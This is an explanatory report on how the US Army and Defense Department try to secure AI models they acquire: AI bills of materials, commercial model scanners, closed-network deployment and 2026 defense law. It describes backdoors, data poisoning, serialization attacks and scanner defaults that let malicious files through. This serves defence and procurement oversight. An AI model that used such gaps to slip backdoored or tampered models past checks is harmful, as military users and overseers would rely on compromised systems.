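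A vendor may not hand over the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs only the models' outputs. It gives the suspect model and its supposed parent many random prompts and checks whether they agree more often than an unrelated model and the parent would. The test needs this baseline because any two language models will sometimes give the same answer by chance. But similar answers don't prove that one model inherited the other's weights, as Thakur and Khoury point out about behavioral comparisons in general. A match would still give a program office good reason to ask the vendor for the weights.

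## The Army's attempt at an AI bill of materials

One purpose of an AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is to have suppliers declare a model's ancestry on delivery, so that buyers seldom have to work it out from the weights. The US Army began considering whether to ask its suppliers for AI BOMs in May 2023, but had backed away from the idea by April 2024.

### What the Army asked for

The idea of an Army AI bill of materials came from Young Bang, then principal deputy to the Army's top acquisition official. He told reporters at a conference in Philadelphia that the Army was "toying with the notion of an AI BOM", modeled on the software bill of materials, which lists the components of an ordinary program. According to C4ISRNET's *US Army may ask defense industry to disclose AI algorithms* (2023), he wanted to rule out trojans, hidden triggers and poisoned data, and said, "It's not to get at vendor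 IP" (intellectual property).

By August he was calling AI BOMs "critical" but also inviting companies to object. Breaking Defense's *The Army wants to use AI BOMs to ‘catch up’ to China* (2023) quotes him as saying they might answer "that's basically RIP", although "our IP" would make more sense.

The Army planned to try an AI bill of materials in Project Linchpin, its first formal program for building, testing and delivering AI models. The program would serve intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin* quotes Bharat Patel, who led the work, describing it as "all the boring parts of AI", meaning infrastructure, standards, governance and process.

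On October 30, 2023, the office in charge of Linchpin, PEO IEW&S (2023), asked companies how to produce an AI BOM automatically. It wanted answers of no more than seven pages by December 1. The request was market research and committed the Army to nothing. DefenseScoop's *Army issues new RFIs for Project Linchpin artificial intelligence initiative* lists the three parts the Army had in mind:

- a software bill of materials for the components used to build and validate the model;
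- the model's architecture, training data, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and intended use;
- the lineage of the data.

Breaking Defense's *Army moving out on AI BOM concept for Project Linchpin* (2023) reported that the office also asked that day about models that detect objects in satellite images and in video from ground vehicles. The drone contractor's vehicle detector therefore resembles the models Linchpin was supposed to handle.

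### Trail of Bits' answer

Trail of Bits, the company behind Fickling, liked the concept but warned against treating a model as ordinary software. *Trail of Bits’s Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI* gives examples of attacks that a list of components would miss. An attacker may be able to corrupt a model by controlling the order of its training data, and quantization can introduce a backdoor. The Army's version also left out specialized hardware and products that send their queries to another company's model over the internet.

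They advised the Army to combine the list with signatures, hashes, safe file formats and checks on the computers used for training. They also wanted the list to record how people labeled the data, as well as every later change to the data or the model. And they asked for a database of AI weaknesses, like the CVE catalog, because a list of components is much less useful without one to check it against.

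They wrote that compiling an AI BOM by hand would be too expensive for all but trivial systems, partly because much of the information belongs to other companies. They estimated that automatic tools would cost $2 million to $4 million to develop, and the database a similar amount. These estimates may have been optimistic. In February 2024, Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* said that practical tools for tracing data automatically were "still years away".

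### The "baseball card"

On April 22, 2024, Bang told reporters at the Pentagon that the Army was working on an "AI summary card". He compared it to a baseball card, with "certain stats about the algorithm" and its intended use. Demarest's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler ‘baseball cards’* quotes him as saying the card was less detailed and not "necessarily threatening to industry about intellectual property". Breaking Defense reported an "industry outcry" and called the AI BOM dead on arrival, but Bang said talks with companies would continue.

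The law firm Wiley had explained why the companies were worried in *Department of Defense is Tackling AI Challenges, Considering Bills of Materials*. The companies spend heavily on their algorithms, and they feared that a customer might reverse-engineer what they handed over or let a competitor see it. Bang consistently replied that the Army only wanted to understand the security risk.

The companies' objection was reasonable but probably overstated. Nobody could rebuild a model from an AI BOM alone, because it doesn't contain the weights, but the hyperparameters and data lineage the Army had asked for could save a competitor a lot of experimenting. The objection is much weaker for models from public hubs. Patel seemed most worried about those, and asked of open-source models, "who touched that model, could there have been poisons or anything?" A contractor that starts from public YOLO weights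 gives away no secret of its own by naming them, except perhaps how much of its product is its own work. The Army could have kept the requirement for public models and dropped the rest. The card, as Bang described it, doesn't seem to include a model's ancestry.

The other half of the new plan was for the Army to check models itself. Companies would bring their models into a pipeline that the Army owned, where it could test and retrain them on military data. Bang argued that poisoned data and trojans are easier to keep out of a controlled environment. *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* (Volkwine, 2024) reports that his team had drafted a framework called #DefendAI for the risks of outside algorithms. The Army also put $30 million of that year's small-business funding into its "Automated Detection and Prevention" category. That is several times what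 Trail of Bits estimated for AI BOM tools, so their price was probably not what stopped the Army.

In-house testing has an advantage over a bill of materials because it doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty. But the detectors in the TrojAI competitions often failed on unfamiliar backdoors, and retraining a model doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

The Army did go ahead with software bills of materials (SBOMs) for ordinary software. In August 2024 its acquisition chief, Doug Bush, ordered program offices to require them in most new contracts by February 2025, with an exemption for cloud services. Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024) reports that the Army planned a similar list for data but had not adopted a formal AI BOM policy. An SBOM could show that a detector uses the Hydra library, for example, but not whose weights the detector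 started from.

### One detector, field by field

Two later documents give a fairly clear idea of what the Army would have received. The first, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), made version 1.7 of CycloneDX a formal standard. CycloneDX is a common format for bills of materials and has a section for machine-learning models. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the second on May 12, 2026. It lists 50 "minimum elements" for AI, to be added to those for ordinary software. Its seven clusters cover the bill of materials itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

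The table fills in the main fields for the contractor's finished detector, using invented entries. Most of the CycloneDX names come from CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*.

| G7 element | CycloneDX field | Entry for the detector | What the buyer can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, version, producer | name, version, publisher | Vehicle detector 2.1, from the contractor | Supplier's word, unless a signature confirms the issuer |
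| Hash value and algorithm | hashes | SHA-256 hash of the ONNX file | Fully, from the file |
| Model properties | modelArchitecture | YOLO network, 8-bit | Mostly, from the file |
| Input and output properties | inputs, outputs | Video frames in, boxes and labels out | Mostly, from the file |
| Lineage (part of the description) | ancestors | YOLO weights from a named Hugging Face account | Partly, by comparing weights with the named model |
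| Training properties | approach | Supervised, then retrained | Supplier's word |
| Dataset provenance | datasets | Army footage; original data unknown | Supplier's word, except for data the Army provided |
| Dataset sensitivity | classification | Controlled, for the Army footage | Supplier's word, except for data the Army provided |
| Known limitations (part of the description) | technicalLimitations | Untested in snow | Supplier's word, or the buyer's own tests |
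| Model license | licenses | License of the original weights | By checking the original maker's terms |
| Security controls | No single field | Access limits, input filters | Supplier's word, or an inspection |

CycloneDX also has a field for accuracy, which a buyer can check only by running the model on its own test footage.

The hash ties the list to one particular file. CycloneDX's worked example, for a text-to-speech model, doesn't include a hash, though the format has a place for one, so a recipient couldn't tell whether the list described the file they had.

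The fields that a buyer can check from the file mostly describe the model's form. The buyer has to take the supplier's word for the fields that cover Bang's original worries, poisoned data and hidden triggers. Those entries still have some value. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) points out that a supplier may be in breach of contract if its product differs from its bill of materials. And if somebody later finds a backdoor in those YOLO weights, a program office with good records can quickly look up every system built on them.

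The G7 group writes that its elements "are not mandatory" and that a list alone is not enough for security. Friedman, who led the US government's work on software bills of materials until July 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine that he liked many of the clusters but that many were "hard to measure". In their memo, Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum, and that elements such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to complete consistently. They suggest 21 fields as a starting point for a standard.

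They also accept that the best-known commercial developers often treat training data as a trade secret. They would keep the training data field and have the supplier mark missing information as a "known unknown". As a first step, a contract could require the supplier only to keep its own records and answer specific questions, such as whether a product contains a certain model. This would address much of the industry's 2023 objection, but the buyer would have to trust that the records exist and are adequate.

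### From lists to test results

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots in which people filled in an AI BOM. The research comes from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military.

The first, Smurf, produced a form with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. A completed form didn't mean anyone understood the model's security. Many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the forms by hand was too much work at scale.

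For the second pilot, OPAL, the team tried the form on the laboratory's generative AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that was unpublished or unverified. The team concluded that each question should address a specific threat, as questions about hashes and signatures address tampering, and that developers and operators need separate questions. More fundamentally, it found that a list of components doesn't show how they combine to create a vulnerability.

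The third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), therefore replaced much of the form with automated tests. Only eight of its 41 fields are required: the model's name, identifier, version, license and file hashes; a policy on permitted file formats; a scan for forbidden ones; and a record of what happened when the loader enforced the policy. The team tested it on a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The loader accepted an intact safetensors file, blocked a pickle file and rejected a safetensors file with one altered byte.

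Any loader that checks files against a list of hashes should pass those tests. AIRS is more useful for the signed record it produces, which a program office could put in an authorization package.

The tests of the model's behavior were much less convincing. One probe looked for contaminated training data by measuring how predictable certain texts were to the model. Its AUC was 0.646 on a contaminated model and 0.512, little better than guessing, on a control. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, it flagged half of the contaminated items. But the test used only 30 items, and the probe also flagged 27% in the control, where a probe that can't tell the difference would normally flag about 5%. Nathanson and colleagues say such probes are suitable for deciding what to examine further, not for accepting a model.

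AIRS covers only text-based language models. Its hash and format checks would work on a vehicle-detection model with little change, but its behavioral probes would need replacing. In October 2025 the team found that CycloneDX 1.6, a bill-of-materials format, had no obvious place for most of AIRS's results. A rival format, SPDX 3.0, had room for the identity and evaluation fields but not for loader policies or probe results.

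### The position in late 2026

In October 2025, Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, the new head of the office that ran Project Linchpin, said the project would "probably get rebranded" as "AI and ML tools", according to *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025). The Army planned to fold it into NGC2, its next-generation command-and-control network, but Chaney didn't expect the Army to give up the capability.

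There is no public sign that the Army has revived the full AI BOM or settled on a standard summary card. Officials now describe inspection instead. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Joe Welch, who oversees command-and-control modernization, said that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. He didn't say whether those scans open the model files inside an application. In October 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) launched Project Gatekeeper to speed up the adoption and accreditation of commercial software. Given that goal, the Army seems more likely to accept automated test results than to ask for a long questionnaire.

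Others still support AI BOMs. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy lieutenant, recommends an AI BOM standard to fill a gap in the Pentagon's 2026 directives. In Congress, Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed changing the Pentagon's purchasing rules to prohibit certain contracts, presumably those without an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to compile AI BOMs internally already, possibly in anticipation of a government requirement. Those contractors would find it harder to argue that producing one costs too much.

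## HiddenLayer and Protect AI in defense use

The Army would need scanning tools to inspect models itself instead of relying on suppliers' lists. HiddenLayer and Protect AI are the most visible sellers of model scanners to defense customers. Both publish plenty about what their products do, but much less is public about who in the military uses them.

### What HiddenLayer's scanner looks for

HiddenLayer's Model Scanner reads more than a dozen file formats and sorts its findings into 11 categories. The table, based on HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels*, shows the categories most relevant to the contractor's vehicle detector.

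| Finding | Severity | Main formats listed |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs when the file loads | Critical | Pickle, PyTorch, Keras, NeMo, GGUF |
| Functions that could form part of an attack | High | Pickle, PyTorch, HDF5 |
| Logic added to the computation graph | High | ONNX |
| Signs of tampering with the file format | Medium | Pickle, PyTorch, HDF5 |
| Instructions to load code from elsewhere | Medium | JSON configuration files |
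| Malware stored in the weights | Low | HDF5 (used by older Keras models), safetensors |

The low rating for malware in the weights makes sense for most companies, but hidden payloads are a bigger concern on closed networks, so a defense program probably shouldn't adopt this ranking unchanged.

HiddenLayer's ratings also change over time. According to its *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025), HiddenLayer lowered hidden payloads from medium to low in March 2025 and raised suspicious functions from medium to high. After that update, a program that blocked everything rated medium or above would have started admitting files with hidden payloads, with no change to its own rule.

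Since February 2025, HiddenLayer's Model Scanner has recognized Python scripts but not scanned them, and the release notes through September 2025 list no change. The fake OpenAI model that HiddenLayer exposed in May 2026 carried its malware in a script. Unless HiddenLayer had added script scanning by then, a contractor who ran only Model Scanner on the model's folder would have missed the malware.

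HiddenLayer says its Model Genealogy feature, added in August 2025 for ONNX and safetensors files, can also trace a model's ancestry. The release notes mention "signatures", which suggests the feature compares a file with known families of models. If so, it might recognize a popular YOLO model but not an obscure one. It wouldn't work on the contractor's original PyTorch file, only on the ONNX version.

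These descriptions all come from HiddenLayer. Its researchers have published real attacks, including ShadowLogic, which the company's scanner has checked for since October 2024. But no independent test of the scanner's detection or false-alarm rate seems to have been published.

### What the scanner produces

For each file, the scanner reports the format, the functions and classes a pickle imports, any findings and an overall severity. HiddenLayer's *Airgap Installation* includes a sample report on a small classifier saved as a pickle. The file has 11 imports, and the scanner rated it "safe" in about a quarter of a second. The report also counts files that failed to scan and files of unknown type, so a pipeline can refuse a model if either count is above zero.

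The scanner can also write an AI bill of materials in CycloneDX format, according to HiddenLayer's *Command-Line Arguments*. This saves work, but a list compiled from the model file can't cover the training data. HiddenLayer's documentation is inconsistent about hashes. The command-line page describes them as optional, yet the sample report contains one. A contractor should turn the option on to make sure hashes are included.

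The scanner runs as a container, so a contractor can make it a step in an automated build. It can also monitor a model registry. HiddenLayer's *Securing AI for National Resilience* describes a link to the registry of Databricks, a data-processing company. A small program checks the registry on a schedule, sends each new model version to the scanner and tags it from "safe" to "critical". A new version can therefore be in the registry for a while before it is scanned, and staff should not be able to use it until the scan is finished.

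### Guardian under Palo Alto Networks

Protect AI makes ModelScan and the commercial scanner Guardian. Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported that it completed its purchase of the company on July 22, 2025. In October, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had finished building Protect AI's technology into its product Prisma AIRS. The scanner is now part of AI Supply Chain Security, which also checks "skills", the packaged instructions and code that AI agents load.

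Palo Alto Networks' *Supported Model Formats* (2025) lists all the main formats and several made for particular chips. One of these is NVIDIA's TensorRT, which HiddenLayer doesn't list and which the contractor might need if the drone carries an NVIDIA computer. The Palo Alto Networks list doesn't show how thoroughly the scanner checks each format.

Palo Alto Networks' *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security* explains that customers set up separate groups of rules for models from different sources. The rules cover malicious code, permitted formats, licenses and the author's identity. Each rule can block a model or only record a warning, and a model that breaks any blocking rule fails the scan. A program office could set stricter rules for models from Hugging Face than for those in its own storage. Users can't delete scans, which makes the records more useful as evidence for an authorization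 package.

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Supply Chain Security* claims a response time under 200 milliseconds and more than 3 million third-party items already scanned. No scanner can download and read a model of several gigabytes that quickly, so the figure presumably describes looking up an earlier result, which the contractor's retrained detector would not have. The company also lists "neural backdoors" among the threats it covers, and a buyer should test this claim on models with known backdoors.

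The best outside evidence for Guardian is that Hugging Face, a very large public site, relies on it as one of several scanners. However, Guardian missed all 20 of the specially prepared files that Pradhan and colleagues uploaded there.

### Default settings that let files through

An automated build usually uses the scanner's exit code to decide whether to continue. The command-line versions of the two scanners have nearly opposite defaults. The table draws on HiddenLayer's command-line documentation and Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models*.

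| Scanner and setting | Threat found | Scan error |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, default | Build continues | Build stops |
| HiddenLayer, findings treated as errors | Build stops | Build stops |
| Palo Alto Networks, default | Build stops | Build apparently continues |
| Palo Alto Networks, errors set to block | Build stops | Build stops |

A pipeline that checks only the scanner's exit code would accept a file with a critical finding under HiddenLayer's default. With Palo Alto Networks' default, it would probably accept a file that made the scanner fail, which is how attackers got past PickleScan. Each vendor offers an option that prevents this, and a program office reviewing a contractor's pipeline should ask to see that the option is on. Developers who call Palo Alto Networks' scanner from their own Python code have to write the blocking step themselves.

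### SHIELD and the defense record

On December 23, HiddenLayer (2025) announced it had won a place on SHIELD, a Missile Defense Agency contract with a ceiling of $151 billion. SHIELD supports Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system. The announcement's headline includes the $151 billion figure, which makes HiddenLayer's award sound enormous.

Under SHIELD, an indefinite-delivery/indefinite-quantity contract, the government agrees on general terms with many companies, which may then compete for specific orders. The ceiling is the most the government can order from all of them combined over up to ten years. According to the Department of War's *Contracts For Dec. 2, 2025* (2025), the agency committed no funds with the basic award and will commit them only as it places orders.

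The Missile Defense Agency received 2,463 offers for SHIELD and made 2,440 awards, equal to 99% of the offers. It made 1,014 on December 2, 1,086 on December 18 and 340 on January 15, according to the official notices in HigherGov's *Missile Defense Agency (MDA) SHIELD Multiple Award IDIQ Contract* (2026). The work ranges from weapon design to facilities engineering, and cybersecurity is one of 19 areas. A place on SHIELD lets a company compete for orders, but it is almost no evidence that the agency wants a model scanner. HiddenLayer's announcement doesn't mention any orders under the contract.

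Sweetspot, a site that compiles federal contract data, lists $500 from the Missile Defense Agency to HiddenLayer, presumably the minimum that contracts of this kind guarantee. The other $3,124,359 listed for HiddenLayer comes from three Air Force awards.

Two of those awards are probably research contracts that the company had announced. HiddenLayer (2023) reported $1.25 million from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, to apply its security platform to Air Force problems. HiddenLayer (2024) reported another $1.8 million for a project with the University at Buffalo on detecting and responding to attacks on AI systems. Together they account for all but about $74,000 of the Air Force total.

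The 2023 contract comes closest to a documented military use of the scanner. Daigle (2023) wrote in *AI contract with U.S. Air Force will secure smart systems* that HiddenLayer planned to install Model Scanner and two other products, but no public report seems to describe where the Air Force installed the scanner, which models it checked or what it found.

HiddenLayer has also announced listings in a catalog that Amazon's cloud business runs for US intelligence agencies and on the Pentagon's Tradewinds marketplace, where it became "Awardable" in June (HiddenLayer, 2026). Tradewinds holds pitch videos from companies that have passed a competitive assessment. A listing there makes buying easier but isn't a sale. HiddenLayer's page for government customers includes the phrase "Trusted by Government and Defense Leaders". It quotes the security chiefs of the National Football League and GitLab,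 among others, but identifies none of them as a serving official.

There is less public evidence of defense use for Protect AI. In April 2025, Protect AI and Leidos, a large government contractor, announced that they would work together to secure AI across US government systems. The companies said they "aim to" provide security to defense and intelligence agencies, among others. They named no contract, agency or installed system.

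A month earlier, Protect AI had urged the White House to have every AI model in defense systems scanned and automatically blocked if it failed. Protect AI's *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports this partly by stating that researchers had found thousands of models on Hugging Face with serialization attacks or architectural backdoors. Zhao and colleagues found only 91, so Protect AI was probably counting much more broadly. The advice is reasonable, but Protect AI stood to gain from it as a seller of scanners.

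There appears to be no public evidence that either company's scanner is in routine use on a US military network, but this doesn't rule it out. HiddenLayer says it currently works with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Public data omit classified contracts and normally list purchases made through a reseller under the reseller's name. A program office that wants a reference customer will have to ask the vendor for one, perhaps in a classified setting.

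### Running a scanner on a closed network

HiddenLayer first released a version of its software for closed networks in November 2025. The company calls it the first product designed to protect AI models in fully classified, disconnected environments. HiddenLayer's *Airgap Getting Started*, however, recommends the cloud version wherever customers can use it, because new features reach the closed version later and some need the internet. It says the scanner works the same in both.

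To install the scanner on a closed network, staff download it on a connected machine, carry it across and load it into a private software repository. According to HiddenLayer's *Prerequisites*, the scanner needs at least 168 gigabytes of memory. The full web console also requires a database, a message system, file storage and a search service. That is a lot for a small unit to provide, although the scanner can run without the console.

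The scanner is itself outside software with access to every model the unit receives. HiddenLayer's installation guide has no step for checking a signature on the download, so the program office should ask for one. The container also has the fixed label "airgapped" instead of a version number, so a later download under the same label could contain different software. Staff should record the version shown in the scan reports.

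**Importing new rules.** HiddenLayer issued 21 releases between June 2024 and September 2025, most of which changed what the scanner detects or how accurately it does so. A unit that installed the version of February 19, 2025, and waited six months to update would have lacked a check for a Keras flaw that attackers can exploit even in "safe mode", as well as new rules for ONNX graphs and for functions in ultralytics, the library behind many YOLO models. The guide doesn't describe a separate file of rules, so a unit presumably has to import and approve the whole container again for each update.

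Palo Alto Networks' scanner is harder to use on a closed network. The company's *Install AI Model Security* has customers fetch a login token from its cloud and describes no offline mode. The company promises that private models stay in the customer's environment during a scan, but the software still contacts the cloud service. The product also draws on the company's threat intelligence, which a closed network can't query. A defense buyer should ask whether an offline version exists and what it leaves out.

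Some rules depend on where a model came from. A check on the Hugging Face author, for example, presumably no longer works once the contractor has copied the YOLO weights to a disk. These checks, like up-to-date scans, are better done on the connected side, and staff can carry the results across with the file.

Someone still has to decide what an alarm means, although HiddenLayer's public-sector brochure promises less reliance on cybersecurity specialists. HiddenLayer notes in its definition of "suspicious functions" that they aren't inherently malicious. Palo Alto Networks has a rule for TensorFlow models that either blocks all unfamiliar operations or allows all of them, according to cdot65's documentation for an unofficial version of the tool. An analyst therefore can't approve one harmless custom operation that a military model needs without also allowing every other unknown operation.

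An analyst on a closed network also has less help. The links in HiddenLayer's explanations of its severity levels need an internet connection, and the vendor's support staff can't look at a classified file. The unit should import the documentation and the source code of the main libraries along with the scanner. It should also decide in advance who can release a blocked model, because when a mission is waiting, that decision might otherwise fall to whoever has the administrator password.

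### Models that arrive without a file

The Pentagon can't scan a model's files if it never receives them. In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there on August 31. The companies supply these models as services, so the weights presumably stay on servers that they or their cloud providers run.

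All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's category for sensitive but unclassified data. Like an ordinary authorization, this clearance covers the hosting environment, not the model.

Vendors can also deliver a model in a sealed container, a software package that contains the model and runs on the customer's own computers. The three arrangements give the department very different access.

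| | Open weights | Sealed container | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the department receives | The model files | A package with the model inside | A connection |
| What it can scan | All the files | The package, and the model if it isn't encrypted | Nothing |
| Where malicious code in the model file would run | On the department's computers | On the department's computers, inside the container | On the vendor's servers |
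| How it can tell that the model has changed | By comparing hashes | By comparing hashes of the package | Only from the vendor, or from changed answers |

Open weights are the easiest to inspect, but they often come from the least accountable sources. A stranger who uploads a model to Hugging Face has signed no contract with the department and has much less to lose than OpenAI or Google. A vendor's hosted service also keeps serialization attacks off the department's own machines. But a successful attack on the vendor's servers could expose whatever the department had typed into the service, and a scanner on a military network would not detect it.

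Whether a sealed container can be scanned depends largely on the contract, because a scanner may need someone to unpack the container first, and the license may forbid that. If the vendor has encrypted the weights, the scanner can't read them, because they are decrypted only in memory while the vendor's software runs. The program office can still run the container in isolation and watch what it does, as a dynamic scanner would. It could also ask the vendor to scan the unencrypted model in front of a government inspector and record the hash of the package built from it.

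For hosted models, security companies sell monitoring instead. HiddenLayer's AIDR sits between users and the model and checks messages in both directions. It can look for attempts to manipulate the model or for personal data in its answers, but it does not inspect the model's weights. In the company's sample configuration, most alerts don't block the message, so an administrator has to choose what to block. AIDR could check traffic on GenAI.mil only if the portal's operators routed it through AIDR.

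The department could test a hosted model by asking it questions, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that questions alone can't reveal every backdoor. Test results also apply only to the version tested. A program that depends on a hosted model could require the vendor to announce each new version and keep the old one available until the program has repeated its tests.

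## The 2026 defense authorization law and official guidance

A program office that wants such terms in a contract currently has to negotiate them itself. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy, took effect on December 18, 2025 and moved toward department-wide rules. Section 1512 requires a security policy for AI, section 1513 requires a security framework and contract rules, and section 1532 bans certain models because of who made them, but none of these sections requires anyone to scan model files.

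### A policy that must address serialization attacks

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for the Department's AI systems and the models they use. The policy must address seven kinds of threat, including "model serialization attacks", model tampering and supply chain attacks. It must also cover security throughout a system's life, standards for testing and auditing, and staff training.

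Laws rarely name a threat this specific, and doing so makes it harder for the Department to treat a model as ordinary software. But the policy only has to "address" the threat. The Department could arguably satisfy the section by requiring a scan before anyone loads a model, accepting only formats that can't call code, or merely advising programs to consider the risk.

The section also required a report to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in the Department's defenses, assess the risk from authorized and unauthorized AI software (including models from foreign countries of concern), and analyze how commercial security products could help. The section describes these products as "security management, access, and runtime capabilities", which may or may not include file scanners.

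### A framework that reaches the weights

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a framework of security standards for the AI that the Department acquires, including its source code, training data and weights. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. It must also include an evaluation of commercial platforms for "continuous monitoring and assessment". If the Department includes file scanners and publishes the results, this evaluation could provide the independent tests that HiddenLayer's scanner still seems to lack.

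The Department must then change its contract rules, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework. The rules would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the Department. If the contractor in the drone example sells its detector to a drone manufacturer, only the manufacturer has an agreement with the Department, so the Department would have to make the manufacturer pass the requirements down to the contractor.

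The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems. This suits a leading language model, whose weights a foreign government might try to steal. The vehicle detector is a less attractive target for theft because anyone can download the weights it started from. The main danger to the detector is tampering, which Section 1513 also covers, so the Department could still set strict rules for it, provided the Department considers the drone's purpose as well as the model's capability.

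*CMMC for AI?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell, notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It compares them with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors that handle certain regulated data. CMMC began with the defense law for fiscal 2020, and the Department completed its rules only in autumn 2025. At that pace, the section 1513 rules would arrive in about 2031.

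In July 2026 the Department suspended the second phase of CMMC, which was due in November, after complaints about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). Section 1513 requires the Department to build on existing programs such as CMMC wherever feasible, so the suspension could also delay the AI framework.

### What the Department has issued

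As of early December 2026, the Defense Department appears not to have published a policy or report under section 1512, or a framework or contract rule under section 1513. The Washington Examiner's August commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, published about three weeks before the section 1512 report was due, described the report as still pending.

The Department may still have met its deadlines. Neither section requires it to publish anything, and both the report and the section 1513 status update, which was due in June, go to congressional committees. But contractors can't follow a policy they haven't seen, and new contract rules would have to be public to have any effect.

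The Department has issued other AI rules in the meantime. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction in force since September 8. Software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software", and include that record with the evidence about the software. Code written by AI counts as "unverified input" and goes through the same security reviews as code written by people.

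This covers AI used to write software, not AI built into the finished product. If the contractor used an AI assistant to write the drone's video software, the assistant would belong in the record. The YOLO weights in the detector apparently would not, unless somebody also used them to generate or test software. It would make sense to treat downloaded weights as unverified input too.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Department's contracting policy office sent acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI that meets the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Department can therefore produce AI contracting guidance within a year when its leaders make it a priority.

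### Why the tailoring guide only advises

Until a new policy appears, the July 2025 AI cybersecurity tailoring guide is probably the most useful public document for a program office. The Department of Defense describes its contents as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets the people responsible for each system choose appropriate and feasible measures. "Tailoring" means adjusting standard security controls to fit a particular system.

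The binding rules are in separate instructions, which the guide cites. One requires every system to have a valid authorization before it operates. A program must therefore assess its model and convince an authorizing official that the risk is acceptable, but it can largely choose which evidence to present.

This flexibility has reasonable grounds. The guide covers everything from cloud services to autonomous vehicles, and each part of the Department sets its own tolerance for risk. Authority over AI is also divided. The chief information officer's team wrote the guide, while other offices are responsible for testing, acquisition and AI policy. A binding rule that named particular tools would quickly go out of date. A basic minimum would still be compatible with these constraints, such as scanning an outside model before anyone loads it for the first time.

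For models from outside suppliers, the guide warns about poisoned training data and compromised commercial products. It recommends putting security standards in the contract and reviewing the supply chain again whenever a supplier releases new functionality. It also says that existing instructions require the Department's organizations to hold suppliers to the same security standards as themselves. This is feasible when the supplier is a company under contract, but not when it is an anonymous Hugging Face account. The best substitute is probably to make the contractor as responsible for weights it downloads as for its own code.

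### A scan report as evidence for authorization

Each model goes through a process called "Assess Only", in which a cybersecurity team evaluates the model and adds the findings to the package for the system that will host it. An assessor reviews the package, and an authorizing official makes the decision. The guide says models need checks of integrity, code and supply-chain risk, and gives an example of a standard control for each. The table shows how the contractor's evidence might fit.

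| Evidence | Control named in the guide | What the evidence would show |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash or valid signature | SI-7 (integrity) | The program office has the file that the contractor issued |
| Scan report | SA-11(1) (code review) | The scanner found no code it considers dangerous |
| Download record and list of ancestors | SR-8 (supply-chain risk) | Where the contractor obtained the original weights |

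A scan report needs more than the word "passed" to be useful. It should give the hash of each scanned file, the scanner's name and version, the date, the settings, and any files the scanner skipped or couldn't read. The assessor can then compare the hashes with those of the delivered files and check whether the scanner was up to date. The package for the drone should contain at least two reports, one from a scan of the original PyTorch file before anyone loaded it and one from a scan of the final ONNX file.

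The guide's process for handling scan results suits ordinary software flaws better than planted code. If a team can't fix a serious flaw before deployment, the authorizing official can refuse the system or approve it with a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the remaining weaknesses and when the team will fix them. Such a plan works for an outdated library, but if the scanner finds a reverse shell in a model file, the program should reject the file and find out how the code got there.

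The guide's initial checks also include a search for flaws with CVE numbers. A malicious model normally has no CVE number, so a form with space only for those numbers would leave nowhere to report it.

Another military organization can reuse the evidence instead of repeating all the tests, a practice called reciprocity. It should still compare the hashes and run a new scan.

The guide calls scanning "only an element" of managing risk. It also says that authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance should inform their decisions. A behavioral backdoor could therefore be missed, because the cybersecurity team may leave it to the testers, and the testers may measure only average accuracy.

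### The advice of eight national agencies

New Zealand's NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the joint guidance of March 2026, carries the names of agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It isn't binding either, and each organization decides which measures to adopt. Its advice on model files is more specific than the Pentagon guide's, though:

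- Use weights-only formats or fixed computation graphs, and turn on safe loading options.
- Keep a registry of model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, and repeat the checks for each new version.
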